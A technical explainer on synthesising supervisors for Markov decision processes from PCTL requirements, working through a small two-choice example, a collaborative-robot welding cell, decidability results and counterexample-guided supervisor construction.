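# Formal guarantees from PCTL supervisor synthesis in safety-critical autonomous systems

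## What is a supervisor, and what does a PCTL requirement say?

A supervisor is a component that keeps an autonomous system safe by forbidding certain actions at each step. It leaves the choice among the remaining actions to whatever steers the system, such as a planner, a learned program or a person. In supervisor synthesis, an algorithm computes the supervisor from a probabilistic model of the system and a formal requirement. This provides a proof that the requirement holds in that model, whichever allowed actions the system chooses. Engineers can write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), for example to state that the chance of a collision within 50 steps must be at most 1%.

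*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) studies a factory welding cell at a UK company, where an operator works alongside a fixed robot arm and a spot welder. A range finder detects people near the welder. The paper computes a safety controller that stops the machines when the range finder reports someone close, signals the operator to leave, and resumes work once the area is clear. In the model, the operator walks in on the running machines with a probability of 10%, the range finder misses the entry with a probability of 5%, and a hazard that is not handled in time leads to a mishap with a probability of 20%.

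Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of the risk, though the real model is much more complex (in its most detailed version, some hazard is present in more than 12,000 states). With no controller, the risk on one such occasion is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. With a controller that reacts to every entry the range finder reports, it is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. A better controller cannot reduce this to zero as long as the sensor sometimes fails.

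Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, contrast models that only list the possible outcomes of an action with models that also give their probabilities. A model that only lists outcomes supports an absolute guarantee that the system stays safe whatever the environment does. The welding cell could not meet that guarantee, because the list would always include a failed sensor. If the model includes probabilities, one can aim for a bound on the probability of failure instead.

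### The model

The standard model with probabilities is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a finite set of actions, some of which are available in each state. A transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each available action, these probabilities add up to 1. Each state is labelled with the basic facts that hold there, such as "collision" or "stopped", and a requirement can refer only to facts that have a label. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) uses probability to quantify uncertainty in the environment and the choice between actions to represent decisions. The model assigns no probabilities to these decisions because they are the part to be controlled.

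A very small MDP, the *two-choice example*, illustrates most of the ideas with numbers. It comes, with one correction, from *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019).

- At the initial state s0, action a leads to s1 with probability 0.6 and action b leads there with probability 0.4.
- At s1, action c leads to the bad state s2 with probability 0.6 and action d leads there with probability 0.4.
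- All other outcomes are harmless, and a run that reaches a harmless outcome or s2 stays there for good.

A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far. The literature also calls it a "strategy", "scheduler", "adversary" or "controller". A deterministic policy chooses one action, while a randomised policy assigns a probability to each available action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use the whole run up to that point.

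Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the chain induced by the policy. If a memoryless policy picks action a in state s with probability σ(s, a), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Σ σ(s, a) · T(s, a, s′), summed over the available actions. For a history-dependent policy, *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses whole histories as the chain's states, which can make the chain infinite even when the MDP is tiny.

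The two-choice example has four deterministic policies. Suppose the requirement is that the chance of reaching s2 be at most 0.21:

| Policy | Chance of reaching s1 | Chance of s2 from s1 | Chance of reaching s2 | At most 0.21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | no |
| (a, d) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | no |
| (b, c) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | no |
| (b, d) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | yes |

The correction concerns the bound. Cubuktepe and colleagues print it as "at least 0.21", but they count 0.36 as a violation and 0.16 as a success, so their numbers need "at most". (They give the values for (a, c) and (b, d); the two values of 0.24 follow by the same multiplication.)

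Randomised policies give probabilities between those of the four deterministic policies. If a policy picks a with probability x and c with probability y, it reaches s2 with probability (0.4 + 0.2x)(0.4 + 0.2y). This is 0.25 when x = y = 0.5, which is too high, and 0.2025 when x = y = 0.25, which just passes.

All of this assumes that the state is fully observable. In the welding cell it is not, so Gleirscher and Calinescu's model has separate conditions for the operator being at the welding spot and for the range finder reading "close". A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this difference between the state and what is observed. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), in *Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning*, define it as an MDP together with a finite set of observations and a function O, where O(s, z) is the probability of observing z in state s. An ordinary MDP is the special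 case in which each state always produces an observation unique to it.

A policy for a POMDP can use only the history of observations and actions, so it treats two runs with the same history alike, even if the operator's position differs between them. The history still gives information about where the operator is. If the range finder never gives a false alarm, its silence lowers the probability that the operator has walked in, from 10% to about 0.6% (0.005/0.905). This updated distribution over the hidden states is called a belief state.

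### How to read a formula

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula φ is true or false of a state, and a path formula ψ is true or false of a run. Zhang and colleagues give the grammar as follows:

```
φ ::= true | α | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p [ ψ ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

Here α is any label, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The symbol ⋈ stands for one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, the number p is the threshold, and k is the horizon. The path formulas work like this:

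- X φ ("next") holds if φ is true after one step.
- φ1 U≤k φ2 ("bounded until") holds if the run reaches a state where φ2 is true within k steps, and φ1 is true in every state before that one.
- φ1 U φ2 ("until") is the same without the time limit.

The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula by comparing the probability of the runs that satisfy it with the threshold. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and F≤k is its bounded version. G φ ("always") means that φ holds in every state of the run. G is not in the grammar, but a requirement that G φ has probability at least p can be written as a requirement that F ¬φ has probability at most 1 − p.

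With these, the opening example becomes

`P≤0.01 [ F≤50 collision ]`

The chance of a collision within 50 steps is at most 1%. One of the properties that Gleirscher and Calinescu list for the welding cell has no step limit. With 0.999 as the threshold, it is

`P>0.999 [ G ¬mishap ]`

The formula requires the chance that no mishap ever happens to be greater than 99.9%. Here "ever" means within one production cycle, because the model's runs end with the cycle. If each of a thousand independent cycles carries a risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one mishap is about 63%. The same formula would be much harder to satisfy in a model whose runs lasted for years. The time horizon is therefore part of a requirement's meaning, and a threshold is hard to judge without it.

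Until formulas can combine safety with getting something done:

`P≥0.95 [ ¬close U≤20 welded ]`

With a probability of at least 95%, the robot finishes the weld within 20 steps and the operator does not come close before it finishes. A robot that never moves would probably satisfy the collision formula, but it fails this one because it never finishes the weld.

Because P produces a state formula, and path formulas are built out of state formulas, one P can sit inside another:

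`P≥0.99 [ G ( close → P≥0.95 [ F≤3 stopped ] ) ]`

(The arrow, "if … then", can be written using "not" and "and".) The inner part is true in states from which the machines stop within three steps with a probability of at least 95%. The whole formula means that, with a probability of at least 99%, the inner part is true in every state in which the operator is close. So the 95% requirement applies again each time the operator comes near, and it depends on what could happen next, whether or not it does happen. Yin and colleagues use a similar requirement to explain why some applications need a logic of branching futures. Their robot must have an exit path to a safe region at every instant, though it need not take it. Inspecting single runs one at a time cannot show whether this requirement is met.

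### All policies, or one

The probability operator is easy to misread for an MDP, because the chance of reaching s2 is defined only once a policy is fixed. The field has two conventions for dealing with this.

In model checking, `P≤p [ψ]` is true in a state if the probability of ψ is at most p under every policy. A tool therefore checks an upper bound by computing the highest probability that any policy can produce, and a lower bound by computing the lowest. In the two-choice example, the highest probability of reaching s2 is 0.36, so `P≤0.21 [ F s2 ]` is false at s0.

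Synthesis means finding a policy under which the formula is true, or establishing that none exists. Here the policy (b, d) satisfies `P≤0.21 [ F s2 ]`, because the probability of eventually reaching s2 in the Markov chain it induces is 0.16.

One easily missed difference between the two conventions is how they treat negation. Under the all-policies convention, `P≤0.21 [ F s2 ]` and `P>0.21 [ F s2 ]` are both false at s0, the second because (b, d) stays below the threshold. In a Markov chain, exactly one of the two formulas would be true.

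Nesting is another. Ohlmann and colleagues point out that in synthesis a single policy serves for the whole formula, whereas in model checking each probability operator may in principle go with a different one. The two-choice example is big enough to show the effect. Consider

`P≥0.9 [ X P≤0.5 [ F s2 ] ]`

which means that, with a probability of at least 90%, the next state is one from which the chance of reaching s2 is at most one half. Under the all-policies convention s1 is not such a state, because action c would give 0.6. Only the harmless outcome counts, and a leads to it with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6, so the formula fails whatever happens at s0. Now fix the policy (a, d). From s1 this policy reaches s2 with probability 0.4, so s1 does count, and the formula holds with probability 1 to spare against the required 0.9. The all-policies calculation had ruled s1 out on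 account of an action that (a, d) never takes.

### Supervisors and policies

Supervisor synthesis combines both conventions. Finding a supervisor is a synthesis problem, but the requirement must hold under every policy that selects from the choices the supervisor leaves open.

*Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Lin, 2017) defines a supervisor as a finite automaton, a machine with limited memory, that tracks the states and actions of a run and disables certain actions as the run proceeds. Applying a policy to an MDP gives a Markov chain, which has no choices left, whereas applying a supervisor gives another MDP with fewer choices. The requirement must then hold in that MDP under every policy the supervisor allows.

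With a threshold of 0.21, the supervisor for the two-choice example must forbid a at s0 and c at s1. That leaves only (b, d), so the supervisor allows only one policy. With a threshold of 0.25, forbidding c alone is enough. The system may then choose freely between a and b, and the probability of reaching s2 will be 0.24, 0.16 or something in between.

A policy can meet the threshold of 0.21 by randomising so that it picks a and c a quarter of the time. A supervisor that allows all four actions cannot enforce those odds, because the system chooses among the allowed actions and might pick a and c every time. The supervisor therefore has to be safe for every choice it allows.

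Although a single optimal policy would be simpler, Wu and colleagues argue that a system with several allowed actions at each step copes better with unexpected changes at run time, and that a designer can add further constraints later. A supervisor is also useful where another component already makes the decisions and the engineer only wants to limit it. Shields, which check each proposed action and replace the ones they reject, serve the same purpose. For the welding-cell controller, by contrast, Gleirscher and Calinescu select one policy from the many that their model permits.

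A supervisor can also forbid too much. If it disabled every action, the system would avoid the bad state but could do nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore require their supervisors to be non-blocking, meaning that at least one action stays enabled after every history that can arise within the horizon. Their supervisors are for POMDPs and follow observations instead of states, so the PCTL requirement has to hold for every observation-based policy the supervisor still allows.

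### Where the parts came from

Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control in the 1980s, before supervisors were used with probabilities. It was for discrete-event systems, such as factory lines and communication networks, where the order of events is what matters. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a supervisor is a map from the events so far to the set of events that may come next. A supervisor cannot disable uncontrollable events, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet.

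Their best-known illustration is a maze of five rooms with a cat and a mouse. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, which stays open. It must keep the animals from ever being in the same room, ensure that both can always return to where they started, and otherwise give them as much freedom as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave its room first, but the other must then stay in its own.

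Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduce the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest set of legal event sequences that uncontrollable events cannot take the system outside. This set defines exactly how much freedom a supervisor can leave the system. The theory classifies each sequence as legal or illegal, without assigning it a probability.

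The probabilities came from a different field, the verification of randomised algorithms. In the 1980s, researchers who wanted to prove these algorithms correct built methods for computing the probability that a program satisfies a formula. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) credit Hansson and Jonsson with proposing PCTL for Markov chains in 1994, and Bianco and de Alfaro with proposing it for MDPs in 1995. The early uses they describe were mostly checks on a finished design, such as a network protocol. They see a clear shift in recent years towards computing controllers from the requirement itself, most apparent in robotics and autonomous systems.

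## When can a policy that meets a PCTL requirement be found?

The first step in computing a controller from a requirement is to find the lowest and highest probability that any policy can give to a path formula, which is the same calculation used to check a finished design. If the requirement puts one bound on one path formula, this calculation also yields the policy. The task is harder when several probability operators have to share a policy, and no algorithm can tell for every PCTL requirement whether a suitable policy exists.

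### Computing the probability

Take the bounded until φ1 U≤k φ2, and write x(i, s) for the highest probability of satisfying it from state s with i steps left. Then:

```
x(i, s) = 1    if φ2 holds in s
x(i, s) = 0    if φ2 fails in s, and φ1 fails too or i = 0
x(i, s) = max over a of  Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(i−1, s′)    otherwise
```

The algorithm starts at i = 0 and works up to i = k, so it computes the last step of a run first. With min in place of max, it computes the lowest probability. For F s2 in the two-choice example, the values are:

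| Steps left | Highest, from s1 | Highest, from s0 | Lowest, from s1 | Lowest, from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Further rounds change nothing because every run has settled after two steps. Actions b at s0 and d at s1 attain the minimum, so the calculation also gives the policy (b, d).

The best action can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which reaches the exit in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise strands it, or a slow route, which always reaches the exit in two steps. The robot should take the fast route with one step left and the slow route with two or more. An optimal policy for a time-bounded formula may therefore need a step counter, though it never needs to randomise.

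An unbounded until has no last step to start from. The probabilities still satisfy x(s) = max Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′), but so may other numbers. If a state has a "wait" action that leads straight back to it, then x(s) = 1 always solves its equation, even if the run can never reach φ2. The correct values are the smallest solution, and a linear program finds them. It minimises the sum of all x(s), subject to

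`x(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′)` for every state s and action a,

with x(s) fixed at 1 where φ2 holds and at 0 where both formulas fail, and no x(s) below 0. In the two-choice example the constraints are x(s1) ≥ 0.6, x(s1) ≥ 0.4, x(s0) ≥ 0.6 · x(s1) and x(s0) ≥ 0.4 · x(s1), and the smallest solution is again 0.6 and 0.36. For the lowest probability the program maximises instead and the inequalities turn round, after a graph search has set x(s) to 0 wherever some policy can avoid satisfying the formula altogether. Some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the optimum.

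A model checker handles a nested formula from the inside out. It finds the states where the innermost probability operator is true, marks them with a new label, and then treats that label like any other. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston et al., 2022) shows that this takes polynomial time for a Markov chain, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A bounded operator takes about one matrix multiplication per step of its horizon, so the 50-step collision formula needs about fifty.

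### When value iteration stops too early

Linear programs become slow to solve on models with millions of states. PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, therefore also offer value iteration, which runs the bounded recursion for more and more steps. The values approach the true probability from below, and a stopping rule is needed to end the iteration.

Stopping the iteration once no value changes by more than a small tolerance, such as one millionth, can give a result far from the true probability. Suppose a state returns to itself with probability 0.9999998, and otherwise moves to a bad state or a safe one with probability 0.0000001 each. The true chance of ending in the bad state is 0.5. In the first round the computed value rises from 0 to 0.0000001, which is less than a millionth, so the iteration stops and reports a risk of one in ten million. Measuring the change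 relative to the current value gives a better estimate, but one that is still far too low. With the same tolerance, the iteration stops after about 900,000 rounds at 0.083.

The error is dangerous for a safety requirement because underestimating the risk can make `P≤0.01 [ F bad ]` look true when it is false.

Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the tool can stop when the gap is small enough. In the example, reaching an accuracy of one millionth takes about 69 million rounds, but the answer is right. The "wait" action can hold the upper sequence at 1 forever, so the algorithm first merges any group of states in which a policy could circulate indefinitely. Other sound variants guess an upper bound from the lower one and then verify the guess. PRISM and Storm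 both include sound methods, but a user may have to switch them on, and anyone whose proof relies on a tool's output should report which method produced that output.

### One policy for the whole formula

Synthesis cannot simply work from the inside out, because whether an inner formula is true in a state depends on what the policy will do there. But trouble can start even without nesting. Suppose that s1 in the two-choice example is an inspection point that the system should visit at least half the time:

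`P≥0.5 [ F s1 ] ∧ P≤0.21 [ F s2 ]`

Either bound is easy to meet alone, but no deterministic policy meets both, because b reaches s1 with probability only 0.4 and a leads to s2 with probability at least 0.24. A policy that chooses a or b with equal probability, and then always takes d, meets both bounds by reaching s1 with probability 0.5 and s2 with probability 0.2, so randomisation can be necessary.

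A policy can also need memory. Bordais and colleagues give an example with a state that the system leaves with probability 1/2 under one action and 1/4 under another. They require that, for as long as the system is in that state, the chance of leaving within two steps is exactly 5/8 and the chance of leaving on the next step is either at least 1/2 or at most 1/4. The second condition rules out randomising between the actions. The chance of leaving within two steps is 3/4 if the policy uses the first action twice, 7/16 if it uses the second twice, and 5/8 if it uses each once, in either order. The policy therefore has to alternate, which requires remembering which action it took last.

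Sometimes no finite amount of memory is enough. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, prove this with the formula

`P>0 [ G ( ¬stop ∧ P>0 [ F stop ] ) ]`

which requires a positive chance that the system never stops while always remaining able to stop. (The robot that must always have an exit it need not take is a similar case.) Their winning policy keeps a tally that goes up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4 in each round. Only when the tally is at zero does the policy risk a move that may stop the run. The tally tends to drift upwards, so with probability 2/3 the run never stops, yet a long enough streak of bad luck could still end it. A policy with finite memory can only count so far. While stopping remains possible under such a policy, its chance within a fixed number of steps never falls below some positive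 minimum. The run is therefore certain either to stop eventually or to lose the possibility of stopping.

### What the search costs

Several reachability bounds at once, or several avoidance bounds, are still manageable. Ohlmann and colleagues list both classes as solvable by linear programming, even when policies may randomise and use memory. The trick is to choose different variables. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. For the inspection example the program is

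```
y(s0,a) + y(s0,b) = 1
y(s1,c) + y(s1,d) = 0.6·y(s0,a) + 0.4·y(s0,b)
y(s1,c) + y(s1,d) ≥ 0.5
0.6·y(s1,c) + 0.4·y(s1,d) ≤ 0.21
```

with no variable below 0. The first two lines make sure that the system leaves each state as often as it enters, and the last two are the requirement. Everything is linear, although the chance of reaching s2 was a product when written in terms of the policy's own odds. One solution sets y(s0,a), y(s0,b) and y(s1,d) to 0.5 and y(s1,c) to 0. Dividing each number by the total for its state gives back the coin toss followed by d.

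The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but it can grow exponentially with the number of bounds. A policy may have to track which of n goals the run has already visited, which can multiply the number of states by up to 2ⁿ.

For arbitrary PCTL formulas, the answer depends on which policies the engineer will accept. The results below assume that the policy sees the current state; hidden states make the problem harder. With memoryless deterministic policies, the problem is NP-complete. A given policy can be checked quickly, because fixing it leaves a Markov chain, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no one expects a method that is fast in every case. Trying every policy is feasible only for tiny models, because a hundred states with two actions each allow about 10³⁰ policies. Brázdil and colleagues note that the problem remains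 NP-complete even if the only temporal operator is "eventually, with probability 1".

A memoryless policy that randomises may need irrational probabilities to meet a PCTL requirement. Brázdil and colleagues construct a requirement that forces three of a policy's probabilities to have pairwise products of exactly 1/2, so each must equal √½, about 0.707. They use this to show that synthesis for such policies is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem whose exact difficulty had long been unknown.

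Published upper bounds for this search also differ. Brázdil and colleagues state that it needs only polynomial space, but Bordais and colleagues traced that claim to its source and found a proof only of the weaker result that exponential time is enough. The exponential-time bound is therefore the one to rely on for full PCTL.

### Is PCTL synthesis undecidable?

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Ohlmann and colleagues contradict themselves about whether PCTL synthesis with history-dependent policies is undecidable. They call it undecidable in their introduction but list its decidability as unknown in their table of results. In their discussion of related work, they say the undecidability proofs are for logics slightly more expressive than PCTL, such as one that adds step bounds to their version of PCTL. The contradiction appears in both the November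 2025 preprint and the version published in May 2026.

The 2006 paper by Brázdil and colleagues, which the introduction cites, settles the matter. Its Theorem 3.4 proves that the problem is undecidable for PCTL itself, whether or not the policy may randomise. The formulas in the proof contain no step bounds and no comparisons between probabilities. They use only "eventually" and "always", with the conditions "probability 1", "probability above 0" and "probability exactly 5/8". PCTL can express the last of these as a lower and an upper bound together:

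`P≥5/8 [ F φ ] ∧ P≤5/8 [ F φ ]`

So the introduction is right and the table is wrong.

The proof turns a policy into a record of a computation. Brázdil and colleagues start from a simple kind of program with two whole-number counters, which is powerful enough to carry out any computation. The policy encodes a counter's value by making a certain choice that many times. The formula then has to check that the next value, J, correctly copies the old value, I, although both can be arbitrarily large. In their illustration, the formula refers to an event whose probability is

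`1/2 + 2^−(I+4) − 2^−(J+4)`

This equals 1/2 exactly when I = J. A synthesis algorithm could therefore decide whether any such program can return to its first instruction infinitely often, and no algorithm can do that.

The construction depends on demanding an exact probability, which few safety requirements would do. An algorithm can still find a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement, if one exists, by listing all such policies and checking them one by one. If none exists, the search never ends. Brázdil and colleagues prove that the problem remains undecidable when only finite-memory policies are allowed, so no algorithm can detect every case in which none exists. Yin and colleagues name full automation, with no need for a designer to treat each case separately, as one of the two properties wanted from controller synthesis. For unrestricted PCTL, an engineer whose search has run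 for a week may be unable to tell whether to wait or change the requirement.

There is also no general way to detect requirements that contradict themselves. Chodil and Kučera (2025) prove in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is true in at least one Markov chain, even if "eventually" and "always" are its only temporal operators. The question had been open for about thirty years.

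The problem becomes decidable again if every temporal operator in the formula has a step bound, because only the choices up to some fixed step then matter and a randomised policy becomes a finite list of unknown probabilities. Bordais and colleagues turn the requirement into polynomial inequalities over these unknowns, which standard algorithms can solve. In the two-choice example, the inequality requires the product given earlier for randomised policies to be at most 0.21. The method covers the 50-step collision formula and nested formulas of the same kind, though the number of unknowns can grow exponentially with the horizon.

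Bordais and colleagues also consider step-bounded requirements that must hold in every state the system can reach. The nested formula for the welding cell would be one of these if its outer threshold were 1 instead of 0.99. For deterministic policies with memory, they give an algorithm that runs in doubly exponential time. If the policy may also randomise, the problem becomes undecidable in their logic, which adds comparisons between probabilities to PCTL.

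The formula's probability thresholds can also be restricted. Brázdil and colleagues show that exponential time suffices for deterministic policies if the formula uses only "eventually" with probability 1 or above 0, and "always" with probability 1. *Strategy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes and Branching-Time Logics* (Brázdil and Forejt, 2007) proves the same time bound for a fragment of a richer logic.

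| Requirement | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several avoidance or several reachability bounds | any | polynomial in the size of the model |
| Any PCTL formula | memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
| Any PCTL formula | memoryless, randomised | exponential time is enough |
| Every operator step-bounded | any | decidable, in exponential memory space |
| "Eventually" with probability 1 or above 0, "always" with probability 1 | deterministic, with memory | exponential time is enough, and some cases need it |
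| Any PCTL formula | history-dependent | undecidable |

### Continuing PCTL

None of these fragments is well suited to a requirement such as "stay out of situations that are too risky", with no time limit and a threshold below 1. The closest candidate is *safe PCTL*, which allows negation only on labels and replaces until with the weak until, φ1 W φ2. A run satisfies this formula if φ1 holds until φ2 does, or holds forever. A run that violates such a formula does so after finitely many steps. Whether synthesis for safe PCTL is decidable remains open, because the 2006 proof also needs lower bounds on the probability of reaching something, and safe PCTL has no "eventually" operator to express them. The published version of Ohlmann and colleagues' paper adds that the problem is NP-hard for memoryless randomised policies.

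Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm for a part of safe PCTL that they call *continuing PCTL*. Its grammar is short:

```
φ ::= α | ¬α | φ ∧ φ | P≥p [ ψ ]
ψ ::= φ1 W (φ1 ∧ φ2)
```

The fragment has no "or" and no "next". φ1 must still be true when φ2 becomes true. Probability operators can be nested to any depth. Setting φ2 to false gives G φ1, so the fragment includes every combination of avoidance bounds. It can't express the welding cell requirement that the machines stop within three steps.

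Nesting one probability requirement inside another can change which policy is best. In one example, a system can take either of two routes. The first avoids harm with probability 3/4, but half the time it passes through a state from which the chance of avoiding harm is only 1/2. The second leads directly to a state from which the system avoids harm with probability 2/3. The first route is better if the requirement only bounds the overall probability of avoiding harm. But only the second meets the nested requirement that, with probability at least 7/12, the system always stays in states from which it avoids harm with probability at least 7/12. The system does this with probability 2/3 on the second route and only 1/2 on the first.

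The algorithm rests on a way of breaking a requirement about whole runs into conditions on single steps. Ohlmann and colleagues build an *augmented MDP*, in which each state also carries a number between 0 and 1 for every path formula in the requirement, and a yes or no for every state formula. The number is a kind of quota, the probability with which the rest of the run must satisfy that path formula. When the policy acts, it also assigns new quotas to each possible next state. If δ(a) is the probability that it now takes action a, and ν stands for the quota, then as long as φ1 holds and φ2 does not, the quotas must satisfy

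`ν(s) ≤ Σ δ(a) · T(s, a, s′) · ν(s′)`

summed over actions and next states. If φ1 is false the quota must be 0, and if both are true it may be as high as 1. A state may carry a "yes" for `P≥p [ ψ ]` only if its quota for ψ is at least p.

In the two-choice example, a risk of at most 0.21 means a quota of 0.79 for G ¬s2 at s0. The harmless outcome can have a quota of 1. If the policy takes b, the inequality becomes 0.79 ≤ 0.6 + 0.4 · ν(s1), so the quota at s1 must be at least 0.475. Action d avoids s2 with probability 0.6, which is enough. If the policy takes a, the quota at s1 must be at least 0.65, and no action there achieves that.

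Ohlmann and colleagues prove that every quota is met if these conditions hold in every augmented state the policy can reach. They show, for each number of steps k, that the chance of no violation within k steps is at least the quota, and then let k grow to infinity. The result would not hold for an ordinary "eventually" requirement, because a policy could pass a quota of 1 from state to state forever, satisfying every inequality without reaching a target state.

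An augmented MDP has infinitely many states, since quotas are real numbers. The algorithm, CPCTL-VI, explores it piece by piece. For each original state, it keeps the best combinations of quotas it has shown to be achievable so far. It starts from states in which some policy can satisfy the relevant formulas forever with certainty, and uses the inequality above to extend the combinations backwards. It stops as soon as the initial state has a combination that meets all the thresholds. The resulting policy uses the current quotas as its memory.

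Every combination the algorithm finds is achievable, even if the algorithm stops early. It also approaches the true values from below, but here those values are probabilities of staying safe, so an unfinished calculation underestimates safety.

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a policy whenever one exists, but their proof needs a *generalised Slater assumption*, which requires that some policy would still satisfy the formula if every threshold in it were slightly higher. To see why this slack is needed, suppose a state returns to itself with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a safe or a bad state with equal probability. The true chance of staying safe is 0.5, and the computed values (0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on) approach it but never reach it. With a threshold of 0.49 the algorithm stops after six rounds, and with a threshold of 0.5 it never stops. A threshold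 of 1 can't be raised, so the theorem doesn't cover formulas that contain one. As printed, CPCTL-VI also has no rule for stopping when no policy can meet the requirement, so it can find policies but can't decide whether one exists.

The experiments are small. A simulated robot must cross a grid to a goal without sliding off the sides, on a floor that is most slippery near the left edge. The inner requirement is a probability of at least 0.6 of not falling off before reaching the goal, and the algorithm maximises the probability that this remains true throughout. On a 7 × 7 grid with a wall down the middle, the best policy takes the right-hand corridor. The average risk of falling is higher there than on the left, but the robot less often gets into a position where the risk is high, as in the example with two routes. A second grid, 9 × 10 with a hole in the wall, produced a trade-off curve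 between the inner and outer probabilities that was not convex, so a point between two achievable combinations may not be achievable. Ohlmann and colleagues had no other method for this class of requirements to compare theirs with. The experiments show that the algorithm runs, but give little idea of how it would perform on a model as large as the welding cell's.

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026), a follow-up paper, uses the quotas in a shield for a system that is still learning. The shield restricts the probabilities with which the system chooses its actions. In the two-choice example with a threshold of 0.21, a system that has taken b and reached s1 with a quota of 0.475 could be allowed to take c with a probability of up to 0.625. A supervisor that can only allow or forbid an action would have to forbid c.

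## How does an algorithm build the supervisor?

A supervisor should leave safe choices open rather than impose a single policy that meets the requirement. One common method starts by allowing every action and computes the worst result that any policy could then produce. If that result violates the requirement, the algorithm extracts a counterexample, which shows how the failure comes about, and uses it to decide what to forbid. It then checks the new supervisor and repeats these steps until a check succeeds.

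### Guess, check and refine

Wu and colleagues use this loop for MDPs with a visible state and requirements of the form `P≤p [ φ1 U≤k φ2 ]`. The automaton that serves as their supervisor reads one state–action pair per step. If the automaton is in state q when the system takes action a in state s, it moves to the state δ(q, (s, a)). If it has no such move, the supervisor forbids a. The supervised MDP, called the product, has pairs (s, q) as its states:

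`T((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′)` if δ(q, (s, a)) = q′

An ordinary model checker can compute the highest failure probability in this product. The automaton's state serves as memory, so in the same system state the supervisor can allow an action after one history and forbid it after another.

A counterexample to a probability limit consists of a policy and a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. A single path can refute the claim that something never happens, but it rarely refutes a claim about probability. For example, twenty different ways of colliding, each with probability 0.001, together break a 1% limit, although none of them does so alone. In earlier versions of their method, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of paths whose removal would bring the policy back under the limit. The 2017 algorithm removes only the most probable path in each round,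 which is easier to find, and then checks again. It never removes a path that belongs to the policy with the lowest failure probability.

In the two-choice example with the requirement `P≤0.21 [ F≤2 s2 ]`, the loop could run like this:

1. With everything allowed, the worst policy is (a, c), which reaches s2 with probability 0.36. The algorithm forbids c after a.
2. The worst case is now 0.24, either from a followed by d or from b followed by c. Suppose the algorithm forbids d after a.
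3. The worst case is still 0.24, from b followed by c. The algorithm forbids c after b.
4. The worst case is 0.16, from b followed by d, and the check succeeds.

The result is flawed because the system may still take a, and if it then reaches s1, it has no action left. The check misses this because a run stuck at s1 never reaches s2 and so counts as safe. Wu and colleagues argue that their supervisors cannot block the system, because the safest policy always remains allowed and because they assume that all actions available in a state have the same possible next states. The two-choice example satisfies that assumption, but keeping "b, then d" does not help a run that has already taken a. Their argument therefore seems to need a separate check for dead ends. With that check, the algorithm would also forbid a, leaving only (b, d).

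With a threshold of 0.25, the loop stops after the first removal. The resulting supervisor forbids c only after a, whereas a supervisor without memory would have to forbid either a or c altogether.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot in a small grid, with a limit on the probability of entering a certain cell within five steps. With a limit of 0.6, the algorithm took 4 rounds and produced an automaton with 5 states and a worst-case probability of 0.573. With a limit of 0.5, it took 14 rounds and produced 18 states, with a worst-case probability of 0.498. A stricter limit leaves more bad policies to eliminate, and the supervisor needs more memory to tell the remaining good ones apart.

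### Several agents

A joint model of several robots has a state for every combination of their individual states. Ten robots with 100 states each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to check directly. Wu and colleagues therefore give each agent its own supervisor, which follows only that agent's states and actions, and they check the whole system by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. For two agents M1 and M2, the rule is:

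- M1 combined with a simpler model A meets the requirement.
- A allows everything that M2 can do.
- Therefore M1 combined with M2 meets the requirement.

The assumption, the simpler model A, usually groups many of M2's states together, so the algorithm never has to build the full combination. However, A may also allow behaviour that M2 cannot produce, so when a check fails, the algorithm first determines whether the counterexample is real. If it isn't, the algorithm makes A more detailed without changing the supervisors.

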